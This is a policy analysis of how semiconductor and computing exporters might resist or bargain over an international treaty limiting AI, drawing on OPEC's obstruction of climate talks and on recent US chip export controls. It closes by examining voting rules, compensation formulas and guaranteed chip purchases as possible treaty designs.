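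A limit on AI could cost a company that makes chipmaking machines a larger share of its sales than it would cost a chipmaker. Suppose a chipmaker owns 100 machines and orders 30 more each year, 10 as replacements and 20 to expand. If governments stop chip production from growing, it will order only the 10 replacements. The machine maker then loses two-thirds of its sales to that chipmaker, although the chipmaker sells as many chips as before.

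The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would also treat machines more strictly than chips. Machine sales would not be presumed approved, even between member countries. Each would need the consent of an executive council that at first consisted only of the United States and China. If ASML wanted to sell a machine to a South Korean factory, China could veto the sale.

Export figures understate how much the United States depends on selling chips and computing. American companies design many of the chips that TSMC makes, so they can profit from a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia. The United States also bought 34 percent of Taiwan's exports in October. A limit on AI would therefore hurt the American companies that design chips, build data centres and sell AI services, even if American exports hardly changed.

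### A formula for lost exports

A simple formula gives a rough idea of a country's exposure:

share of exports lost = chip share of exports × AI share of chip sales × fraction of AI sales cut

Suppose chips make up 35 percent of a country's exports and half of its chip sales depend on AI. If a limit cuts those sales by 40 percent, the country loses 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 7 percent, of its exports. The table applies the same formula to all three kinds of limit. The cuts in AI sales are illustrative, because nobody has a reliable estimate of them.

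| Limit | Cut in AI chip sales | Exports lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs only | 5% | 0.9% |
| Halt to training more advanced models | 40% | 7% |
| Ban on all new AI chips | 100% | 17.5% |

The result also depends heavily on chips' share of exports and on the share of chip sales that depends on AI. A country with South Korea's November chip share would lose 10.4 percent of its exports from a 40 percent cut. If only a fifth of the first country's chip sales depended on AI, it would lose 2.8 percent from the same cut.

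Price changes make the last number hard to predict. A halt to training would reduce demand, so chipmakers would probably sell fewer chips at lower prices. A ban on new chips would leave them nothing to sell, but a loose cap on production could raise prices enough to increase their revenue, as OPEC's production cuts sometimes do.

The formula also needs a baseline, and chip forecasts are as unreliable as oil forecasts. Taiwan's statistics agency raised its growth forecast for 2026 by more than two percentage points between August and November. It expects exports of $938.6 billion for the year, so a loss of 7 percent would be about $66 billion. If exports grow over the whole year as fast as they did in the first ten months, that loss would be less than a quarter of the increase over 2025. Taiwan would still export far more than in 2025, but companies that had built factories for the extra sales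 could lose a lot of money.

### Countries that rent out computing

Compute exporters buy chips, install them in data centres and rent them to foreign customers. Malaysia does this, mostly in Johor, the state next to Singapore. It also packages and tests chips for export, so a limit on chip production could affect both businesses.

The best-known figures for data centres in the Gulf states are for planned capacity. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. Planned data centres do not yet export anything, but a limit on AI could still waste the money already spent on land and power lines, and take away income that governments were counting on.

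That income would be small next to oil. If each gigawatt earned $10 billion a year in rent, Humain's 1.9 gigawatts would bring in $19 billion, while Saudi Arabia's government received $119 billion from oil in the first nine months of 2026. Much of the rent would also go abroad to pay for the chips. If the equipment for a gigawatt costs $30 billion and lasts five years, it costs $6 billion a year, which leaves $4 billion of the rent for electricity, staff and profit.

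Computing matters more to the Gulf states because they plan for it to replace some of their oil income. They have cheap energy and oil money to invest, and data centres are one of the few new industries that can use both on a large scale. A strict limit on AI would block part of this plan while climate policy was reducing demand for oil, so a government could lose both oil sales and the income meant to replace them. A country that sells both oil and computing is still safer than one that sells only oil, as long as the two markets do not shrink at the same time.

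Limits would affect compute exporters differently. If governments capped the number of new chips but let people keep using existing models, customers would compete for the chips already installed, and the price of renting them would probably rise. Malaysia could profit from its existing data centres, while a country that had only planned data centres might never get the chips for them.

Access to chips could be a bigger worry for the Gulf than demand for computing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers of advanced chips that did not yet have effective rules for the most advanced AI. It says they could resent limits on their access. Under the draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors, they could avoid most of these limits by joining, since members could normally buy chips if they accepted inspections.

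### How dependence on chips differs from dependence on oil

Oil provides about half of the Saudi government's income. TSMC, Taiwan's largest corporate taxpayer, paid nearly NT$200 billion in income tax, according to Washinmura's *TSMC Retains Title as Top Corporate Income Taxpayer* (2026). That is less than 6 percent of the more than NT$3.5 trillion Taiwan collects in taxes each year. Taxes from the company's suppliers and employees raise the industry's share, but it is probably still far below half.

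Much of the loss from an AI limit would therefore fall on companies and households before it reached the treasury. The Taipei Times counted about 1,600 Taiwanese suppliers to TSMC. Liu Pei-chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research told Financial News (2026) that high-paying jobs and engineers' spending had spread the gains through the economy. Taiwan's government could cope with a fall in chip sales more easily than the Saudi government could with a similar fall in oil sales, but the fall would affect more people's pay in Taiwan.

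An oil exporter can pump its unsold oil later, whereas a chip factory that stands idle for a year loses that year's production for good, and its machines become outdated. But unlike an oil field, a factory can often make something else. South Korean memory companies have moved capacity from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use, which is one reason ordinary memory is scarce and expensive. If AI orders fell, they could move some of that capacity back.

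Memory makers that switched from supplying AI to making ordinary memory would earn less, because the extra supply would lower the price. If other customers made up for half of the lost AI sales, the 7 percent loss in the example above would shrink to 3.5 percent. Equipment built specifically for AI chips, such as TSMC's most advanced packaging lines, would be harder to repurpose.

Savers are also more exposed to chips than to Saudi oil, since the Saudi state owns most of Aramco. TSMC makes up more than 44 percent of Taiwan's main share index, according to AllMind's *Asia Centric*, a summary on a financial website. If TSMC's shares lost a quarter of their value and all other shares stayed the same, the index would fall by about 11 percent. Pension funds that follow the index would lose about as much on their Taiwanese shares, even if TSMC had not yet lost any orders.

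Something similar happened in autumn 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending, and wondered whether the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Yet South Korea's chip exports reached a record in November.

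Share prices fell while sales were still rising because the prices reflected the sales investors expected in later years. Serious negotiations over an AI limit could push chip shares down in the same way, long before any limit took effect. But the size of the autumn fall is weak evidence of what a limit would cost, because governments had not agreed on one and investors had several other reasons to sell.

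## Whether chip and computing exporters would act as oil exporters did

An exporter's dependence on chips is not enough to predict how it would respond to a limit on AI. Nigeria's economy depended on oil as heavily as Saudi Arabia's, but Saudi Arabia did far more to obstruct the climate talks. A prediction would also need to account for the other circumstances that made obstruction attractive to the Saudi government, and for how chip exporters have responded since 2022 to American export controls, the nearest thing to an AI limit so far.

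### Six conditions that favoured obstruction

The Saudi record suggests six conditions:

- The country depended heavily on one product.
- It profited from each year of delay.
- The consensus rule gave it a veto.
- It had cover from a larger group, the G77 and China.
- Being blamed cost it little.
- Its leaders seem to have thought strict climate policy more dangerous to them than climate change.

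All six come from one country's history, so it is hard to tell which were essential. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each would apply to chip and computing exporters facing an AI limit.

| Condition | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands | United States | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one product | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not on computing |
| Profit from delay | Yes | Yes | Yes, but small | Yes | For now |
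| Veto | No | Only under consensus | Only under consensus | Almost certainly | Only under consensus |
| Cover from a larger group | No | No | Partly, the EU | Hardly needs it | Yes, the G77 |
| Little cost from blame | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Belief that the cure is worse | Possibly | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly | Possibly |

South Korea and Taiwan depend heavily on exports of chips and servers. Dutch and American exports are far more varied, and the Gulf states have only begun to sell computing.

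A chipmaker could gain more from delaying limits on AI than an oil exporter with the same sales would from delaying climate policy, because selling more chips this year does not leave the chipmaker with fewer to sell later. The Gulf states would profit from delaying limits on AI only until they had filled their data centres with chips. After that, they might support a cap on new chips, because it would raise the rent they could charge for the chips they already owned.

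Whether an exporter has a veto depends on the treaty. If governments negotiated in the UN by consensus, any member state could object, but Taiwan is not a member. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a veto only to the countries on its executive council, which would at first be the United States and China.

Through the G77, OPEC members could present their demands as those of the whole developing world. South Korea and Taiwan have no comparable group to support them. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still belong to the G77 and could describe an AI limit there as an attempt by rich countries to keep a useful technology from poor ones, and many poorer governments might agree.

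Blame works only on governments that care about it. Environmental groups at the climate talks give mocking "Fossil" awards to countries that hold up progress, and De Pryck (2025), in *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, notes that the groups tend to pick countries whose reputation could suffer. The groups cited Saudi Arabia at COP28, so they apparently thought even the Saudi government had a reputation to protect. Taiwan has much more to lose from a bad reputation, because it relies on foreign goodwill for its security. The United States, by contrast, sent no delegation at all to COP30 and faced few consequences.

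Jim Krane, an energy researcher at Rice University's Baker Institute, explained the Saudi fear of strict climate policy in DW's *Weak climate agreement* by saying that telling the kingdom to leave its oil in the ground was "tantamount to saying we support a revolution in your country". Some people in Taiwan see chips in a similar way, as a "silicon shield" that deters China from attacking because the world needs Taiwanese chips. A Taiwanese official who believed this could regard a cap on chip production as a military risk as well as an economic one. US officials who see AI as a race with China could think that a limit would give up the American lead.

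None of these exporters meets all six conditions. Taiwan and South Korea have the most to lose but little freedom to obstruct. The United States has less at stake relative to the size of its economy, but it could block a treaty openly with little harm to itself.

### Dutch cooperation and its limits

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and many of the machines for making them, to China without a licence. It then pressed its allies to adopt similar rules. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and in 2023 it limited exports of some older ones too.

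These governments accepted lost sales without anything like the Saudi campaign in the climate talks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* attributes their cooperation to shared concern about China's capabilities and to alliance politics. Oil exporters had no common rival that made climate policy worth its cost to them.

Dutch cooperation came under strain in 2026 over a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, the bill would cover more of ASML's older machines and tighten the rules on servicing those already in China.

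By June, Dutch ministers were in Washington over the bill for the second time in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do any business in China and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Parliament then wrote to Congress.

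China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. The company's total sales equal about 2.5 percent of Dutch GDP, so losing all its Chinese business would mean losing sales worth less than 1 percent of GDP. The Dutch government nevertheless sent ministers abroad and quarrelled openly with its most important ally. A country can therefore strongly resist a limit on a product even when its economy depends little on that product, if one prominent company would bear most of the loss.

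The Dutch also argued that the bill would defeat its own purpose. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that members of parliament warned that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wanted to protect. This is a serious objection to controls aimed at China, but a much weaker one to an AI limit that China had joined, because that limit would also bind Chinese toolmakers.

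### South Korean exemptions and a failed bargain

South Korean companies mostly asked for exemptions. SK Hynix has 30 to 40 percent of its memory chip capacity in China, and Samsung makes about a third of its flash memory there, so both want to install American tools in Chinese factories. According to 观察者网's *韩国芯片“爆单”背后* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Australian analysis, the United States gave both companies permission in 2023 to bring in tools without asking each time, withdrew it in September 2025, and issued one-year licences in 2026.

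The companies kept investing under these terms. Samsung said it was upgrading its Chinese plant in close cooperation with Washington, according to Коммерсантъ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters report. Yearly licences suit the issuing government because they give companies a new reason to cooperate each year.

In October 2026, SK Hynix tried something closer to OPEC's linkage. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory factories in New York State, which the US government wanted. In return, SK Hynix asked for licences to ship American tools to its factory in Dalian, China, where a building finished in 2023 still had empty space (环球时报, *韩国企业对美国提出一个特殊要求，涉及中国*, 2026, a Chinese account of a Reuters report). Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that Washington did not grant the licences and that Solidigm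 dropped the New York factories.

SK Hynix offered to spend its own money, whereas Saudi delegates in the climate talks held up aid that other governments would have paid for. The company's two projects were also financially linked, because it expected revenue from Dalian to help pay for the New York factories. It had put Solidigm's planned share listing on hold in October, citing market volatility, so it might have cut the American project anyway.

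Lee's article also describes how little the companies' market power protected them. President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent on companies that do not build factories in the United States. The US trade representative proposed considering extra duties of up to 25 percent on Korean goods, partly because two Korean companies hold more than 70 percent of the world market for DRAM, the most common kind of computer memory. A large market share therefore gives a powerful customer a reason to retaliate, even though it also gives the exporting country leverage over its customers.

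South Korean chipmakers have prepared for several outcomes at once. Chen reported in July 2026 that they were replacing some Chinese tools and materials in case American rules tightened (*Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*, 2026). A month later, the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that they were testing Chinese tools that cost 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones. These plans may concern different factories, but in both cases the companies were adapting to controls they did not expect to stop.

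According to the opinion piece *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026), China's state-run Global Times urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure and argued that their country was bearing much of the cost. Lee agrees that Washington may not have given enough weight to Korean commercial interests. If the United States and China disagreed about an AI limit, South Korea could probably get one of them to support any objection it raised.

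### Nvidia and the Gulf states

Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, first responded to the controls by making slower chips for China that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the US government required licences for one of these, the H20. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the rule, and by July the company had assurances that it could sell the chip again. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China.

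The company's influence proved fragile. In November 2026, support for the MATCH Act grew in Washington after press reports linked Huang to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China, according to Stanciuc. Huang resigned for 11 days and faced questions in Congress about export controls and other matters (Betz 2026, *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*). A company that wins concessions through access to politicians can lose them when the politicians no longer want to be seen helping it. Aramco does not face this risk with the Saudi state, which owns it.

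That month the Commerce Department also issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, the service that compute exporters sell. The rule greatly narrowed a fast track for approved packaging companies, to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through shell companies in other countries. The Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) described fears that the rule would hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging firms.

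The Gulf states wanted access to chips and accepted conditions to get it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42, an Emirati AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Saudi Arabia had resisted rules on emissions for three decades, but it had little choice but to accept American rules on AI chips, since it could not make the chips itself. The Gulf states might also accept inspections under an AI treaty if members could buy chips more easily than other countries.

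### Who asked whom for money

The reported Dutch and South Korean complaints about the controls do not include a request for compensation. A government may have asked for it privately, but none has campaigned for it publicly as OPEC has. The nearest equivalent is the American chip factory subsidy programme, begun in 2022, which paid TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix to build in the United States rather than to compensate them for sales lost in China.

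Under the fund that Kuwait and Nigeria proposed in 1997, the governments that restricted trade would have paid the exporters. The United States instead asked chip exporters for money. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for export licences. In July 2026 the US government was seeking a share of South Korean chipmakers' unusually high profits from the AI boom, according to an industry source quoted in *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'* (Lee 2026).

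Perhaps chip exporters did not ask for compensation because they had no treaty article to base a claim on and no yearly conference at which to repeat it. They may also have thought it unwise to demand money from the country that protects them. Or they may have had little to claim for, since the AI boom more than replaced the sales they lost in China.

### Why export controls are an imperfect test

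The controls came from American law and from rules that allied governments adopted themselves. The Dutch government could protest, but there was no meeting at which its objection would have stopped the US Commerce Department. The lack of obstruction in this case is therefore weak evidence of what the Dutch government would do if it had a veto.

The controls also redirected more sales than they ended. When Nvidia could not sell a chip in China, it could usually sell one to an American data centre, and South Korea's chip exports reached a record during the controls. A worldwide limit would leave exporters no unrestricted market, so they might resist it much harder than the controls.

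In one respect, though, the controls may have caused more resentment than a treaty would. The Dutch government says it objects mainly to a foreign legislature deciding what a Dutch company may sell. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) lists economic risks for ASML as a further reason. An AI treaty that the Netherlands had helped negotiate and had ratified would mostly remove the objection about sovereignty, but not the one about money.

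### Reasons to expect obstruction

An AI limit would spread its benefits across the world and concentrate its costs on a small number of companies. If it prevented a disaster, billions of people would be safer without noticing. The companies' shareholders, engineers and suppliers would know exactly what they had lost and could complain to their governments. In Taiwan, pension savers would also complain to the finance minister.

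Some of those losses would come from parts of a treaty that have little to do with training. The draft by Scher and his co-authors would restrict research into better chips and ways of making them. Data centres replace chips partly because newer ones are faster and use less electricity. If chips stopped improving and owners kept them for six years instead of three, replacement orders would fall by half, even if people used AI as much as before. ASML and TSMC spend heavily on research to stay ahead of their rivals, and the restriction would also remove much of that lead's value.

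Exporters could also weaken a treaty through its exemptions. The draft lets the executive council cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows "modest expansion for approved applications". Suppose the cap is 10 million chips a year and each sells for $30,000. Raising the cap by 5 percent would add $15 billion a year to the industry's sales, so chipmakers would have a strong incentive to argue about what counts as modest and which uses deserve approval. They could do this in a technical committee without opposing the treaty, much as Saudi delegates argued over single words in scientific summaries.

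### Reasons to expect bargaining instead

Taiwan buys its most important weapons from the United States, South Korea hosts American troops, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. If Washington wanted an AI limit, these governments would be reluctant to block it.

But Saudi Arabia has also relied on American protection, and it still obstructed the climate talks. The United States seldom used its influence to stop this, and at times benefited from Saudi objections. The chip exporters' dependence on American protection would therefore restrain them only as long as the United States wanted the limit. If a new president opposed the limit, the same dependence could lead them to oppose it too.

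Unlike oil exporters, chip exporters could also offer help with enforcement that other governments need. A European government can tax petrol without Saudi Arabia's agreement, but an AI limit enforced through the chip supply needs inspectors in Taiwanese and South Korean factories and controls on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. Other suppliers could hardly replace TSMC or ASML, and Scher and his colleagues note that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Exporters could ask for money, security guarantees or a seat on the council in return for their cooperation.

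Suppose the countries that want a limit would pay up to $50 billion a year to have one, and Taiwan would lose $20 billion. Any payment between those amounts leaves both sides better off. But several countries could bargain for such a payment. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each held out for $20 billion, they would ask for $60 billion in total and there would be no deal, even if their combined losses were well under $50 billion.

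But the exporters also depend on each other, which makes it harder for any one of them to hold out. TSMC needs Dutch machines, and ASML needs customers in Taiwan and South Korea. Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines for making them to non-members. If the Netherlands joined and South Korea did not, Samsung could lose its supply of new machines.

The United States and China would be in a different position, because they would write the rules as well as sell under them. The industrialised countries at Kyoto mostly bought oil, so OPEC's losses hardly affected their own budgets. A US government that limited AI would reduce the sales of Nvidia and other American companies. That could make the government more careful about exporters' losses in general, but it could also lead it to favour its own companies, for example by allowing American-designed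 chips and restricting rivals' chips. China, which is still building its chip industry, would probably object to any production quota based on past output, since that would preserve the lead of Taiwan and South Korea.

Taiwan could not block a UN treaty and could hardly bargain over one as an equal. Scher and his co-authors suggest copying its arrangement on nuclear technology. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but considers itself bound by its principles. It accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty would be harder for Taiwan to accept, because China would sit on the executive council and could veto decisions about Taiwan's largest industry. Taiwan's main objection might then be about security, which money would not resolve.

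Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands seem more likely to bargain hard over the terms of a limit on AI than to spend decades trying to prevent one, at least while the United States supports a limit. A long campaign like Saudi Arabia's looks more plausible from the United States, which has already shown in the shipping talks that it is willing to pressure other governments into opposing a climate agreement.

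### What published proposals offer exporters

Most proposals for AI treaties cover verification and enforcement in much more detail than exporters' losses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises four sets of international proposals, which include chip registries, caps on computing and new agencies. The summary mentions no payment to exporting countries, but it is too short to rule out that the proposals themselves include one.

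Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They discuss compensating people who own chips in the United States, where the constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. This resembles Germany's payments to coal companies, since in both cases the owners could go to court. The treaty's article on chip production and trade does not offer similar payments to Taiwan or South Korea. It offers exporters continued sales to members, which Scher and his colleagues regard as a reason to join.

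*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues under which countries would cap their production of computing hardware and robots, auction tradable permits and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. If Taiwan sold the permits for chips made there, its government could recover part of what its economy lost because of the cap. But a chip may be designed in California, made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia. All three governments would want to sell the permit, and the description does not specify which of them would.

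### Voting from the start

A new treaty could include a voting rule before any member had a veto to defend. The climate talks never agreed on one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a model. Its members can decide by a two-thirds vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, as long as the majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. An AI treaty could require separate majorities of countries that make chips and countries that use them, so that neither group could impose its wishes on the other.

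In the draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors, the executive council decides by consensus, but the head of the technical body can tighten some limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Failure to agree in the climate talks usually leaves the rules as they were, whereas an emergency restriction under this treaty would apply while the council was still debating it. Either the United States or China could still end the restriction by refusing to approve it.

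Powerful countries are unlikely to accept a rule that lets others outvote them on a technology they consider vital to their security. Exporters without a vote would also be wary of joining, particularly because of how much they would lose by leaving. Under the draft, a country that withdraws must give a year's notice and then send away or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. For South Korea, that would mean giving up much of its largest export industry, so it would have to win any concessions before it joined. This could make the first negotiation very long.

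### Keeping exporters' losses apart from other aid

Article 4.8 of the UNFCCC let oil exporters tie claims for their losses to adaptation aid. An AI treaty could easily repeat the mistake with an article on "countries affected by the limits", which would cover both poorer countries, which may want help obtaining and using permitted AI, and chip exporters, which want help with lost sales. Separate funds, budgets and meetings would make it harder for an exporter to delay help for a poor country. The separate track for the least developed countries partly did this in the climate talks.

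Separate funds would weaken the exporters' position, because they would lose their natural allies. Few donors would volunteer money for Taiwan or the Netherlands if nothing else were under discussion. An exporter whose cooperation the treaty needed could still refuse to join until governments had settled its claim, so the link would reappear outside the treaty text. Separate funds would work best if governments agreed on the terms for exporters first, rather than promising to work them out later.

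### Payments with a fixed formula and end date

OPEC's demand had no upper limit and depended on an imaginary oil market without climate policy. A treaty could instead use sales that people can count:

payment = rate × (reference sales − actual sales)

The reference would be a country's AI chip exports over an agreed period before the treaty, and the compensation rate would fall to zero on a fixed schedule. Suppose reference sales are $60 billion a year and the limit reduces them to $36 billion, a gap of $24 billion. If the rate starts at 25 percent and drops by 5 points a year, the country receives $6 billion in the first year, $1.2 billion in the fifth and nothing after that, for a total of $18 billion. Actual sales would be fairly easy to check because inspectors would already be tracking new chips.

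Choosing the reference period would be much harder. South Korea exported $44.8 billion of chips in June 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. It would want the reference period to include the boom, while the countries paying would want an earlier year. The formula would also compensate for sales lost to an ordinary slump, because it covers any fall in sales, whatever the cause.

The Montreal Protocol's fund avoided some of these problems by paying for results. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million in stages to close its production of CFCs, the best-known ozone-damaging chemicals, by 2010. An AI treaty could similarly provide a fixed sum for closing or converting a particular production line. But $150 million is tiny compared with chip revenues, and the money went to a developing country. Taxpayers would have good reason to object to paying Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands,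 which are rich. The US government, which has been asking South Korean chipmakers for a share of their profits, would find such payments especially hard to defend.

### Guaranteed purchases for permitted uses

Governments could protect part of the exporters' income by promising to buy chips for uses the treaty allows, such as medical research or running existing models. A guarantee to buy a million chips a year at $30,000 each would be worth $30 billion annually. Unlike compensation, it would give the governments chips they could use.

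The purchases could also help enforce the treaty. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the international proposals rely on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough, such as built-in meters that measure how much computing a chip does. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Governments could promise to buy chips with such meters once they existed and retire older chips in exchange. Chipmakers would then earn money from making the limit easier to check.

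Guaranteed purchases would add to the computing power available if the treaty collapsed. Scher and his colleagues want the option of capping chip production because a country with a large stock of chips could start a forbidden training run soon after withdrawing. Retiring an old chip for every new one would reduce this risk but not remove it, since the new chips would probably be faster. Exporters would also press governments to keep adding permitted uses, and a minister who had promised to buy a million chips a year would need to find uses for them.
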